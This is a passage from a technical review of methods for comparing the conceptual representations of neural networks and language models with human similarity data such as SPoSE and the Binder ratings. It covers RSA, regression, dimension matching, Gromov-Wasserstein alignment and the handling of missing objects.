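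Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues dealt with this partly by splitting the triplets by human dimension. They kept only the triplets whose answers VICE predicts correctly, which raises the highest possible score to 100 per cent, and assigned each to the dimension on which the two objects that stayed together had the highest combined score. This gave a separate accuracy for each of 45 dimensions, such as the animal-related one. These accuracies look higher than the overall figure partly because they exclude the ambiguous triplets, so the two aren't comparable.

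Researchers can also transform the network's vectors before scoring them. In the linear probe that Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues used, a square matrix W changes the similarity of objects i and j to

Sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ)·(Wxⱼ)

They fitted W to maximize the likelihood of people's answers under the same softmax formula as in SPoSE, with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on held-out triplets of objects. The accuracy after this step shows what similarities the network's information could support. It no longer describes the network's own similarities, because W may have enlarged tiny directions and shrunk dominant ones.

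### Linear regression: predicting one space from the other

Regression from a network to a human space works like the map from word embeddings to Binder ratings. The network's activations x take the place of the word embedding, so the predicted score on a human dimension is ŷ = b + w·x. Researchers measure the accuracy on objects left out of the fitting:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the human score and ȳ its average over the objects.

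The main weakness of the regression is that it can amplify a unit's output, however small it is. Suppose one unit outputs 0.1 for living things and 0 for everything else, while the other units output values around 10. With a weight of 10, the first unit predicts a "living" dimension perfectly, with an R² of 1. But it adds only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the dot product of two living things, while each other unit adds about 100. Removing the first unit would hardly change the network's similarities or the odd-one-out choices based on them.

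Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues give a more extreme example. One system devotes 99 per cent of its neurons to signal A and 1 per cent to signal B, and another does the reverse. Regression treats the two systems as identical because they represent exactly the same information, while RSA treats them as very dissimilar because most of their activity serves different purposes. Both results are correct, but reporting only one would be misleading.

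Ridge regression reduces the problem somewhat. It penalizes large weights, such as the weight of 10 in the first example, so the small unit gets a smaller weight and a lower R². Researchers often rescale every unit to the same spread first, which removes this effect. Two studies can therefore apply ridge regression to the same network and get different results if only one rescales the units.

The result also depends on which space is used to predict the other. A network that contains all 66 human dimensions and 500 others will predict the human space perfectly, because the regression can give the extra dimensions zero weight. In the other direction, the human dimensions may explain only a small part of the network's activity. A high R² for the human dimensions is therefore evidence that the network has the information, but only weak evidence of how much of the network's space is human-like.

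Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, used simulations to test whether regression or RSA better identifies the correct model of a set of responses. In the standard condition, they generated responses to 200 items from 20 features, then gave each method the true features and a rival set with five of them replaced. They repeated this 1,000 times.

When the responses were a weighted sum of the features, regression identified the true feature set more often than RSA with correlation distances and Spearman's correlation, but not more often than RSA with Pearson's. When the responses were generated by passing the similarity structure through an S-shaped curve, RSA did better than regression with correlation distances but not with Euclidean distances. In simulated brain data, fitting feature weights before RSA improved the match for both the true model and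 its rival, but did not consistently improve the choice between them. A better fit after weighting is therefore weak evidence that one network is more human-like than another.

Ridge regression and RSA usually give similar results on real networks. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2024 study by Soni and colleagues in which the two measures' scores against brain data correlated at 0.73 across many models. With a correlation this high, a very good network should score well on both, but the two measures can still rank networks with similar scores differently.

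### Variance partitioning

Two spaces may predict the same thing equally well because they contain the same information, or because each contains a different useful part. Variance partitioning separates these cases by fitting three regressions, one on space A, one on space B, and one on both together:

Unique share of A = R²(A and B) − R²(B)

Unique share of B = R²(A and B) − R²(A)

Shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B)

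If A explains 30 per cent of the variance, B explains 25 and both together explain 36, then A's unique share is 11 per cent, B's is 6 and the shared part is 19. A's unique share is the combined R² minus B's R², which is easy to get backwards. The accepted manuscript by Xu and colleagues subtracts A's R² instead, which would give B's unique share.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to the brain responses of three people looking at pictures. They compared vectors from LLaMA3-70B, a language model trained only on text, with the 66 SPoSE dimensions. The two spaces explained much of the same variance, particularly in higher visual areas. SPoSE explained more unique variance than the language model did in early visual areas, which process simple visual features. The language model's unique share was modest and came mostly from higher areas. Comparing the two R² values directly would not have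 revealed this pattern.

The shares can still be misleading. If A measures a property well and B measures the same property noisily, A gets a unique share even though B covers the same content. The shared part can be negative when each space helps cancel irrelevant variation in the other, so that together they explain more than the sum of what each explains alone. The shares describe what linear regressions can explain, which is not exactly what the spaces contain.

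Predicted Binder vectors will have no unique share beyond a word embedding if a linear map produced them from that embedding, however well they match human data. Each predicted column is then a weighted sum of embedding columns, which ordinary regression on the embedding can already form.

### Reducing the number of dimensions first

A space with thousands of columns gives a regression more freedom than one with 66. To make their comparison fairer, Xu and colleagues used singular value decomposition (SVD) to reduce the language model's vectors to the size of the comparison space. They describe this as giving a conservative estimate of the model's unique share.

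SVD first rotates the space so that the first column has the largest possible sum of squares, the second has the largest possible sum of what remains, and so on. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting each column's average, so its columns are in order of variance. Only dropping the later columns loses information, and for any number of columns kept, SVD gives the smallest possible total squared error.

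Reducing a network's space can lose dimensions that matter to people even when the squared error is small. In the network that Lampinen and colleagues describe, the first few principal components grouped the inputs clearly by the easy feature and hardly at all by the hard one, even though the network used both. The unit that outputs 0.1 for living things would probably be lost too. Reduction therefore tends to remove the human dimensions that regression can recover but that barely affect the network's similarities. Reduction is useful for describing what dominates a network's space, but it is a poor way to find out whether the network represents a property at all.

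Giving the spaces the same number of columns doesn't make the columns correspond. The 66 columns left after SVD mix properties and usually have negative as well as positive values, and the first column has no special connection to the first SPoSE dimension.

Procrustes analysis deals with this by searching for the rotation, overall scaling and shift that bring one space as close as possible to the other. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, used it to compare 77 models with people. They asked each model for 35,000 similarity choices about 128 THINGS concepts and fitted a 30-dimensional embedding to the answers. They chose 30 because that many dimensions explained over 95 per cent of the variance in the human embedding. Their score was

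R² = 1 − squared error left after alignment / squared variation in the human space

Unlike regression, Procrustes analysis can't enlarge one direction and shrink another, so a human property that the network encodes weakly stays weak. This makes it closer to RSA in practice. Studdiford and colleagues found that scores from the two methods were highly correlated with each other and with scores from centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA that compares dot products after centring. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues warn that researchers compute CKA with several formulas and that the choice can change the result a lot.

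### Rotation, and what fixes the axes

RSA based on dot products, cosines or Euclidean distances can't detect a rotation, as the earlier example with salmon and cow showed. Regression can't either, because it can undo the rotation by changing its weights.

Rotation can change RSA scores when the RSA is based on correlations between vectors. A correlation subtracts the average of each vector's own numbers, and rotation changes that average. The invented vectors for salmon (2, 2, 0) and cow (3, 1, 0) have a correlation of 0.76. After the 45-degree rotation described earlier, they become (2.83, 0, 0) and (2.83, −1.41, 0), and their correlation rises to 0.94 while their cosine stays at 0.89. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues used Pearson correlations between vectors for their RSA, and Xu and colleagues mainly used Spearman's. With such measures, even a PCA that keeps every column can change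 the score, and in simulations by Gao and colleagues, PCA affected how often the methods identified the right model.

Only sparsity and non-negativity determine the SPoSE axes, while the rating questions define the Binder axes. A measure that ignores rotation doesn't take these axes or their meanings into account.

The network's axes can come from three sources, and a match means something different for each of them.

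First, the researcher can use the network's own units. Yamins and Nayebi prove that these are not arbitrary under certain conditions. If a linear map takes one network's activations exactly to another's in two successive layers, and the task actually uses every unit in the earlier layer, then the units of that layer must match one to one, apart from scaling. Intuitively, the nonlinear step between layers acts on each unit separately, so if one network's units were a rotation of the other's, no linear map could match their activations after that step.

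The proof covers ideal cases and extends to small errors, but it applies to pairs of networks, not to a network and a table of human ratings. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi find that the proof's result holds for the parts that compute these additions but not for the residual stream itself. Researchers who take a language model's vectors from the residual stream therefore have little reason to expect individual coordinates to match human dimensions, even if the space as a whole is very human-like.

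A second option is to learn the network's axes from its odd-one-out choices, as Mahner and colleagues did using VICE. These choices depend only on the network's similarity matrix, so the learned dimensions add no information to it. If the human and network matrices were identical, the same method would find roughly the same dimensions in both. The dimensions show which properties match between humans and the network and which do not, though part of any match may come from applying the same constraints to both.

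Third, the researcher can ask a language model the Binder questions. The model's ratings and the human ratings then have the same column names, so the researcher can compare the model's Pain ratings with the human Pain ratings instead of searching for the best match. If the ratings are unrelated, the expected correlation is 0.

In all three cases, matched axes are more informative than matched similarities because they identify the properties the two systems share, but only if the axes are stable. To check theirs, Mahner and colleagues ran the fitting procedure 32 times from different starting values. They matched each dimension of one run to its best counterpart in another using the odd-numbered objects, then measured the correlation between the two on the even-numbered objects. They kept the run with the highest average correlation, which gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16.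 If a human dimension correlates at only 0.6 with its counterparts in other runs on the same human data, a correlation of 0.5 with a network dimension is close to the highest we could expect.

### Dimension matching: pairing the columns

To match dimensions, the researcher correlates the scores hⱼ of a human dimension over all n objects with the scores mₖ of every network dimension, and keeps the highest result:

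match(j) = maxₖ corr(hⱼ, mₖ)

This ignores the scale of each dimension, so a dimension that hardly affects the network's similarities can match as well as one that dominates them. It also ignores network dimensions that match no human dimension.

Because the formula keeps the maximum, the result is above zero even for unrelated spaces. A correlation between two unrelated columns has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), and the highest of 66 such correlations is on average about 2.35 standard deviations above zero. With more candidates the maximum rises further. The approximate chance levels are:

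| Objects | Best of 66 unrelated dimensions | Best of 4,096 unrelated units |
|---|---|---|
| 1,854 (all of THINGS) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 535 (the Binder words) | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 48 (Zheng and colleagues' test set) | 0.34 | 0.50 |

A best match of 0.3 is therefore clear evidence of a relation with 1,854 objects, but no evidence with 48. SPoSE scores are mostly zeros with a few high values, so large chance correlations are somewhat more common than in the table. Mahner and colleagues, when comparing runs, chose the match on one half of the objects and measured it on the other. This removes the inflation from picking the best match, because correlations between unrelated dimensions would then average zero.

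Even so, these chance levels are too lenient for most real comparisons. They assume that the columns have nothing in common, but almost any human space and any competent network will separate broad categories such as animals and food. Suppose that a tenth of the objects are animals, and that two dimensions score 0 on everything else. On the animals, both average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, but they completely disagree about which animals score high. Their correlation is

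(0.1 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 1.25 − 0.01) = 0.78

This is almost as high as the best matches between VGG-16 and people, which reached 0.80, even though the two invented dimensions share only the boundary between animals and other objects. The human dimension might be about danger and the network's about fur.

Shuffling all the object names doesn't solve this, because it also breaks up the shared categories. A stricter test shuffles scores only within each category, so the shuffled dimensions keep their category averages. In the example, they would still correlate at about 0.78. The original dimensions must correlate more strongly than that to count as agreeing about individual animals.

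Another decision is whether two human dimensions may match the same network dimension. Mahner and colleagues did the matching both ways, with and without replacement. Suppose that the correlations look like this:

| | Network dimension 1 | Network dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human "animal" | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Human "plant" | 0.55 | 0.10 |

With replacement, both human dimensions match network dimension 1, and the average is 0.58. Dimension 1 may represent "natural things", in which case the network doesn't have separate dimensions for animals and plants, but the average doesn't show this. Matching with replacement therefore overstates how well a network with a few broad dimensions matches the human dimensions.

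Without replacement, the result depends on the matching procedure. If the researcher first gives "animal" its best match, "plant" is left with 0.10 and the average is 0.35. If the researcher instead chooses the assignment with the highest average, "animal" is matched to dimension 2, "plant" is matched to dimension 1, and the average is 0.53. Researchers who report unique matches should state which procedure they used.

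Counting shared dimensions gives misleading results when one space combines properties that the other separates. Suppose a human dimension is the sum of two uncorrelated properties with equal variance, and the network has a separate dimension for each property. Each network dimension then correlates with the human one at 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the threshold for a match is a correlation of 0.8, the count is zero, even though the two network dimensions add up to the human one and a regression on both would give an R² of 1. If the threshold is 0.7 and each dimension can be matched only once, the count is one, and the other network dimension appears to have no human counterpart.

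The reverse also happens, when people have two dimensions that the network has merged into one. The correlations are again 0.71, but this time the network has lost information, so regression can recover only half the variance of each human dimension. The two cases can't be distinguished from the correlations alone.

Such splits are also common in the human data. When the number of SPoSE dimensions rose from 49 to 66, "plant-related" and "green" became separate dimensions. A network with a single "green plants" dimension would therefore look more human when compared with the 49-dimension version than with the 66-dimension one. It helps to report both how well regression predicts each human dimension and how well the best single network dimension matches it. A large gap between the two suggests that the network spreads the property over several dimensions.

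### Gromov-Wasserstein alignment: pairing the items

The other four measures all start from a list that matches items in one space to items in the other. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, removed this list and tried to recover the matches from distances alone.

Suppose people place the salmon 1 unit from the cow and 4 from the spoon, and the cow 5 from the spoon. A network has three unnamed points, P, Q and R, with P and Q 4 units apart, P and R 1.2 apart, and Q and R 4.8 apart. If P is the salmon, Q the spoon and R the cow, the squared differences between the human and network distances total 0.04 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.08. Swapping the salmon and the cow raises the total to 0.04 + 0.64 + 1 = 1.68, so the first pairing fits better. That pairing is also correct if P, Q and R really do stand for the salmon, spoon and cow,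 respectively.

For larger sets, the method searches for a table Γ, the transport plan, in which Γᵢₖ is the share of human object i assigned to network object k. The best plan minimises

GWD = Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

The sum runs over all i, j, k and l. D and D′ contain the human and network distances, and every object sends or receives the same total share. A plan has a low score if it sends close pairs to close pairs and distant pairs to distant pairs.

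Takahashi and colleagues then found the largest entry in each row of the plan. The matching rate is the percentage of human objects for which that entry belongs to the same object in the network. A random plan would match about one of the 1,854 objects correctly, or 0.05 per cent. They also calculated a category matching rate, which counts a dog assigned to a wolf as correct because both are animals. The two rates distinguish coarse from fine agreement, which RSA does not. Models with similar RSA scores could have very different matching rates.

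The method uses the dimensions only to compute distances, so it cannot identify which properties agree, and rotating a space doesn't change the result if the distances don't depend on the axes. The size of the distances matters because the formula compares them directly. For the human embedding, Takahashi and colleagues trained their own version of SPoSE with a penalty that kept the length of each vector close to 1, and they used cosine distances for the networks.

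The search for the best plan is hard, and it can stop at a plan that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. To reduce this risk, Takahashi and colleagues added a term that favours spreading each object's share over several candidates:

GWD − εH(Γ)

H(Γ) is the plan's entropy, which increases as the plan spreads the shares more evenly. The search covered 500 values of ε, each from a new random start, and the plan with the lowest GWD was kept. A low matching rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the spaces differ or the search failed.

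They also reported the highest matching rate among the 500 plans. Picking out that plan requires knowing the correct pairs, so this figure doesn't test whether distances alone are enough. Its chance level is also higher, because the best of 500 random plans would typically get about five objects right instead of one. Takahashi and colleagues simulated this selection step to set a suitable baseline.

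A high matching rate is strong evidence of shared structure, because the method is very unlikely to match hundreds of objects correctly by chance. A low rate is much harder to interpret, because small and large mismatches count equally. If people and a network arrange a crow and a raven slightly differently, the method may swap the two birds. That counts as two errors, the same as if it had matched both birds to kitchen utensils.

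## Missing words and mismatched objects

All of these measures require the same items in both spaces. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment does not use the known pairing of items, but researchers still need that pairing to check the result. If an object has a vector in only one space, they have to drop the object or supply the missing vector.

Losing a few objects removes a larger share of the data, because RSA works on pairs and the odd-one-out task on triplets, and a pair or triplet is unusable if any of its objects is missing. If researchers drop 10 per cent of the objects at random, about 81 per cent of the pairs (0.9 × 0.9) and 73 per cent of the triplets (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) remain.

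### How objects drop out

Many word embeddings, including Word2vec and GloVe, have a fixed vocabulary and no vector for any word outside it. FastText also learns vectors for fragments of words, which it can combine into a vector for a new word. Xu and colleagues chose it as a baseline because it covers every THINGS concept. However, a vector assembled from a word's spelling may have little to do with its meaning.

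Names of more than one word also cause trouble, because many embeddings have no vector for phrases such as "palm tree" and "lab coat", which are concepts in THINGS. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) averaged the vectors of the separate words, so the vector for "palm tree" also includes the hand sense of "palm".

Ambiguous names are harder to spot because they can produce a vector that looks fine. Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019), who introduced the THINGS database, gave the animal and the sports bat the identifiers "bat1" and "bat2". No embedding has an entry for "bat1". If a researcher removes the digit, both concepts get the same vector and a cosine similarity of 1. Oneata and colleagues accepted this in their fixed word embeddings, while Huynh left such words out.

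Sense vectors avoid the problem by giving each meaning its own vector. DeConf, which Xu and colleagues also used as a baseline, combines word2vec with the meanings listed in WordNet, and THINGS supplies WordNet identifiers. But this works only for meanings that have both a WordNet entry and a DeConf vector, and Hebart and colleagues point out that WordNet lacks some meanings and splits others across several entries.

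Huynh matched THINGS names to a word-association list exactly, including capitalization. Ignoring capitalization would have added nine concepts, but two of those were personal names in the list.

Researchers also remove objects on purpose. Before testing whether a language model's vectors sort objects into categories, Xu and colleagues excluded concepts that belong to several categories, categories that are part of larger ones, and categories with fewer than ten members, which left 962 of the 1,854 concepts. The vectors put about 91 per cent of these in the right category, but the filter had removed many of the objects that are hard to classify.

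### How little the two human references overlap

Hebart and colleagues started from a list of about 40,000 English words and two-word expressions, and kept the 8,671 nouns with high concreteness ratings. They then removed over half of these by hand. They excluded people in roles ("doctor"), relatives, places people can move around in ("garden"), celestial bodies, times of day, sounds, and things that carry text ("newspaper"). After a naming test, they removed another 1,374 concepts, 706 of them because people used a broader name, such as "bird" for a blue jay.

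Binder and colleagues had other aims, and only 275 of their 535 words name concrete objects. These include words for people, groups and places, such as "airport" and "jungle", which the THINGS rule on places excludes.

Oneata and colleagues report the actual overlap. They found 155 of the Binder concepts in THINGS, which is 29 per cent of the Binder list and 8 per cent of THINGS. Here is how this compares with other selections from the THINGS objects:

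| Selection | Objects | Share of objects | Share of pairs | Share of triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent at random | 1,669 | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| On the word-association list that Huynh used | 1,245 | 67% | 45% | 30% |
| Left after the category filter of Xu and colleagues | 962 | 52% | 27% | 14% |
| Also rated on the Binder attributes | 155 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.06% |

The 155 shared objects form 11,935 pairs, which is enough for RSA, but the objects are much less useful for measuring odd-one-out accuracy. If the human triplets are spread evenly, only about 2,700 of the 4.70 million choices consist entirely of these objects. A held-out tenth would contain about 270 of them, so the accuracy would be uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way.

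There doesn't seem to be a published test of one network against both the SPoSE dimensions and the measured Binder ratings. The closest is Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*. Their network learns a 20-number vector for each of 1,000 image categories by judging whether pictures belong to it. They matched the categories to THINGS by WordNet identifier, which gave 334 concepts, and dropped two that had no Binder vector. The network's dissimilarities, averaged over 30 training runs, correlated at 0.29 with those from the 49-dimension SPoSE embedding and at 0.14 with those from the Binder space. (For single runs, the averages were below 0.1 for both.)

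However, Guo and colleagues scored each object on an attribute by correlating the word2vec vectors of the object's name and the attribute's name, instead of using the human Binder ratings. This let them cover 332 objects when only 155 have ratings. The 0.14 therefore measures agreement with word2vec, and we can't tell from the two correlations which human reference the network resembles more.

Comparing results across references is risky even with real ratings, because the concepts change along with the features. Oneata and colleagues tested 17 sets of vectors on the Binder ratings of the 155 shared objects and on 278 properties of all 1,854 THINGS objects. DeBERTa, a language model, came second on the Binder ratings but seventh on the properties. The different features or the 1,699 extra objects could explain the drop. Scoring the properties on only the 155 shared objects would help to separate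 the two explanations.

### Why the loss is seldom random

Losing concepts at random makes a score noisier but doesn't raise or lower it on average. A carefully chosen sample can match the full set more closely than a random one. Studdiford and colleagues chose their 128 THINGS concepts to vary in familiarity, animacy, size and whether they are man-made. Alignment scores for this sample were almost the same as for the full set.

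Huynh kept only the THINGS concepts that also appear in Small World of Words, a large collection of the words that come to mind when people read a cue word. This retained 87.1 per cent of natural kinds, such as animals and plants, but only 62.1 per cent of artifacts.

Name length and word rarity don't account for most of the gap. Artifacts more often have names of several words, but the gap only falls from 25.0 to 18.5 points among single-word names. Within the rarest quarter of words, the gap is 26.4 points.

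Huynh traces much of the bias to the way the list grew. Its makers began with words from earlier studies of associations and features, then added words that people often gave as responses. Words therefore got onto the list largely because they come to mind easily. People had given all 1,245 of the matching concepts as a response at least once, but had never given 21 per cent of the others. Once Huynh accounted for response frequency, a word's frequency in ordinary text did little to help predict which concepts were on the list. The difference between artifacts and natural kinds shrank by only 35 per cent, so something else must also contribute.

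The bias is larger for pairs and triplets than for single objects. If the losses within each group are random, the intersection keeps 76 per cent of natural-kind pairs (0.871²) but 39 per cent of artifact pairs (0.621²). For triplets, the figures are 66 and 24 per cent.

Suppose that a network gets 60 per cent of natural-kind triplets right and 45 per cent of artifact triplets, and that a test has equal numbers of both. It scores 52.5 per cent. After the intersection it scores

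(0.66 × 60 + 0.24 × 45) / (0.66 + 0.24) = 56 per cent

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found that vision networks represent animals and food better than some groups of artifacts. A set of objects biased toward animals and food could therefore easily make these networks look better, even though the networks haven't changed.

A word embedding and an association list will be missing different words, so these percentages don't apply to embeddings. But an embedding without phrases will also lose more artifacts than natural kinds, because more artifacts have multiword names.

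### What to do about a missing vector

Each remedy brings its own error:

| Remedy | Error |
|---|---|
| Drop the object for every model | The test shrinks, and the model with the worst coverage largely determines what remains |
| Drop it for one model only | The models take different tests |
| Use a zero vector | The object looks unrelated to everything |
| Use the mean vector | All the missing objects look identical |
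| Use the head noun | "Lab coat" becomes any coat, and "hot dog" becomes a dog |
| Use a synonym | Other meanings come in, as when "torch" replaces "flashlight" |
| Predict the vector | The values lie too close to the average and come from another embedding |

Using a zero vector for a missing object causes the most obvious errors. Its dot product with every other vector is 0, so if the other two objects in a triplet are at all similar, the model always picks the missing object as the odd one out. People would pick it about a third of the time, so the model's accuracy on such triplets is close to guessing. With 10 per cent of the objects missing, 27 per cent of triplets contain at least one of them, and a model that gets half of the complete triplets right would score about 45.5 per cent overall. Cosine similarity is undefined for a zero vector because the formula divides by the vector's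 length.

The mean vector looks more reasonable, but it gives every pair of missing objects a similarity of exactly 1. If 185 objects are missing, that affects 17,020 pairs. Two missing objects in a triplet will nearly always count as the most similar pair, even if one is a vegetable and the other a vehicle. If the researcher then centres the columns, the mean vector becomes a zero vector.

A head noun or a synonym at least keeps some information about the object. Both work best when someone checks the replacements by hand and makes sure no other object on the list already has the same vector. Averaging the words of a phrase is a compromise that gives "lab coat" a different vector from "coat".

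Predicted vectors can fill gaps in the human data, as Turton and colleagues proposed for the short Binder word list. But because they rely on text, they are a poor human reference for a language model.

For the main comparison, it is usually safest to drop an object that any model lacks from every model. But a single baseline with a small vocabulary can then reduce the number of objects used to test all the others. In that case, it may be better to leave that baseline out, or to compare it with each of the other models separately on the objects they share.

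### Why scores on different subsets can't be ranked

Dropping an object only for the model that lacks it avoids penalising that model for its vocabulary, but it can inflate the model's score, because the missing words are often rare and may also be the hardest. Suppose that 800 test triplets contain only common objects and 200 contain a rare one. Model A gets 55 per cent of the common triplets right and 40 per cent of the rare ones, which makes 52 per cent overall. Model B has no vectors for the rare objects and gets 53 per cent of the common triplets right. B's score is one point higher than A's, although A scores two points higher on the triplets that both can answer.

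Xu and colleagues dropped objects in this way. Their language model, LLaMA3-70B, predicted 52.4 per cent of human odd-one-out choices, compared with 49.7 for DeConf and 43.5 for FastText. The comparison with FastText is sound because both cover all the objects. The 2.7-point lead over DeConf is less certain if DeConf lacks some of them. The true lead would be larger if the missing objects are hard and smaller if they are easy.

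Huynh requires every concept to have data in every condition, because "a condition scored on a different subset is not a comparison". However, Huynh discloses one case where coverage of the test items differed. A method based on ConceptNet, a database of facts about words, could score 55 items. After Huynh added a step that accounts for how a listener would interpret each option, the method could score 116, and its average fell from 0.651 to 0.472. Part of the fall may come from the additional items. Scoring both versions on the items they share would show whether it does.

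### Mismatches that leave no gap

A complete table can still compare different things. SPoSE describes people's responses to photographs, while researchers usually give a language model words. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, give an idea of how much this matters. They used similarity ratings that eight people had given to pairs of object names, and asked language models for the same ratings. Of the 67 objects, 55 were also in THINGS. These are the correlations with the SPoSE distances for those 55:

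| Who rated the pairs | What they rated | Correlation with SPoSE |
|---|---|---|
| People | Words | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-mini | Words | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-mini | THINGS photographs | 0.69 |
| GPT-5-mini | Cropped photographs on a grey background | 0.62 |

People's ratings of words are far from a perfect match for people's choices about photographs, so a language model that scores 0.73 against SPoSE from words alone may be doing about as well as people would. The people who saw words also gave ratings instead of making choices, and ratings from eight people contain some noise. Oddly, GPT-5-mini matched the photograph-based reference better when it saw words than when it saw photographs. Using different photographs also changed its score by 0.07, more than the gap between many pairs of models.

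Definitions raise a similar problem. Xu and colleagues gave their model a description of each object instead of its name, which avoids the ambiguity of "bat". Given 24 examples, the model produced the right name for 89 per cent of the descriptions, so about one vector in ten may stand for a slightly different concept. A definition also leaves out much of what a photograph shows. The THINGS definition of a badger, for example, mentions its claws and burrowing but not its black and white face. The model erred most often where people had relied on colour, and some of these errors may be due to the missing pictures rather than to how the model organises concepts.

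A photograph may also not match its label. In the naming test for THINGS, ten people typed a name for a representative photograph of each concept. Hebart and colleagues deliberately kept doubtful cases, so a concept could stay in if four of the ten gave the expected name, even if the other six agreed on a different one. For such an object, a researcher may be comparing people's judgments of one thing with a network's vector for the name of another. In *THINGSplus*, Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart (2023) measured how consistently people name each of the 26,107 THINGS images, so researchers can now check whether the doubtful images affect a result.

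An image network's representation of a concept can be averaged over many photographs, as Oneata and colleagues did. This removes the peculiarities of any one picture from the network's representation, but SPoSE still contains those of the single photograph that people saw. Showing the network that same photograph makes the comparison with SPoSE closer, while the average is better for comparison with the Binder ratings, which are about words.

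Zeros can also hide a mismatch, as they do in the Binder ratings when a question doesn't apply to the word. In THINGSplus, typicality ratings are instead missing for objects outside the category in question, so about 97 per cent of a table of objects by categories would be empty. Huynh warns against filling the gaps with zeros. A hammer, for example, would then score 0 as a weapon, even though it would work fairly well as one.

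### What a study should report

A study should report each model's coverage, preferably with a list of the missing objects, and the rule for matching names. It should then score all the models on the objects they share and recompute the noise ceiling for that subset, since people may agree more or less on it than on the full set. Scores on each model's own larger set are a useful addition, but they shouldn't be used to rank the models.

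Results broken down by category, such as the 53 categories in THINGSplus, show whether the missing objects are likely to matter. It also helps to separate scores for pairs within a category from scores for pairs between categories, because losing more pairs of one kind could change which model comes first. In Ogg and colleagues' comparison with human word ratings, the language model Gemma-2-9b scored slightly higher than GloVe over all pairs (0.66 against 0.64), but GloVe scored clearly higher on pairs from the same category (0.80 against 0.69).

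A researcher who has results by category can also correct for a biased subset by weighting each category by its share of the full list. In the example with natural kinds and artifacts, this brings the network's score back from 56 to 52.5 per cent. The correction assumes that the remaining artifacts are like the ones that dropped out, which is doubtful if the remaining ones come to mind more easily.

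## Reading concepts from a network's activations

Before comparing a large language model with people, a researcher has to decide which of thousands of vectors stands for each concept. A word embedding has only one vector for each word, so researchers can look it up. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector of 5,120 activations for each token in each of its 64 layers. These vectors also change with the rest of the prompt.

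### Layer, position and prompt

The way researchers extract a word's vector from a model can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) used linear regression to predict 58 properties of words from the activations in each layer of ten language models. The properties included concreteness, emotion, sensory experience, word frequency and people's reaction times. They obtained each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from a question asking what the word means, and from an average over 50 sentences that contain it.

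Context improved the predictions for all 58 properties and raised the median R² by about 0.11. Averaging over sentences worked best. The differences between the three methods were about as large as those between models.

How well a property can be read also depends on the layer. By the main measure, the final layer was not the best for any combination of model and property, probably because the last layers prepare the prediction of the next token. Word frequency was easiest to read in early layers, and concreteness and emotion in later ones. Using one layer for all 65 Binder attributes will therefore probably favour some over others. But the loss from a poor choice of layer is often modest, since with context the score stayed at 80 to 90 per cent of its peak through much of the network.

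The position of the token matters because most current language models process text from left to right. In "the bat flew away", the activations at "bat" can't reflect the later word "flew". Researchers can put the useful context before the word, or take the vector from a later token. If a word consists of several tokens, they can average the tokens' vectors or use only the last one.

Models that accept pictures can be given either a photograph or a name, and this choice changed how closely GPT-5-mini matched SPoSE in the test by Ogg and colleagues.

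Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared prompts using similarity matrices instead of regression. They extracted vectors for 5,000 nouns from every layer of eight models, either by averaging over 50 sentences or from one of three single prompts, such as the question about the word's meaning. These are the average correlations with three other similarity matrices, across all layers and models:

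| Compared with | Averaged over 50 sentences | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The same model's choices of related words | 0.35 | 0.43 to 0.46 |
| FastText | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| The activations of the other seven models | 0.57 | 0.79 to 0.80 |

The layer that best matched the model's own word choices also depended on the prompt. It was about 30 per cent of the way through the network with single prompts, but about 72 per cent of the way through with averaged sentences.

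Averaging over sentences gave the best results in one study and the worst in the other, possibly because the studies used different measures. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging mixes a word's different senses and topics. Regression can give this extra variation a low weight, while RSA includes all of it. This explanation is uncertain because the studies also used different references, but an extraction method that works for regression may not work for RSA.

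### Cosine, rank correlation and centring

Language models often have a few activations that are much larger than the rest, and these can dominate cosine similarity. For example, the hypothetical vectors (100, 1, 2, 3) and (100, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine similarity above 0.999 because they share the 100, even though their other three numbers are in reverse order. Their Spearman correlation is only 0.2 because it compares ranks, so the 100 counts only as the highest value.

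Xu and colleagues compared vectors from LLaMA3-70B using both cosine similarity and rank correlation. On SimLex-999, a set of human ratings of similarity in meaning, the cosine similarities correlated with people's ratings at 0.71 and the rank correlations at 0.77. On MTurk-771, which measures how related two words are, the cosine similarities reached 0.67 and the rank correlations 0.76. The choice of measure made little difference for older word embeddings.

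They take this as a sign that the rank correlation also captures association. But the rank correlation did better on both sets of ratings, so it may simply be less sensitive to outliers.

Another remedy is centring, which means subtracting the average vector over all concepts from each concept's vector. If every concept has a value near 100 in the first position, centring removes that shared value. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025), a study of 32 language models, centring slightly improved agreement with people in most cases.

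### Naming a concept from its definition

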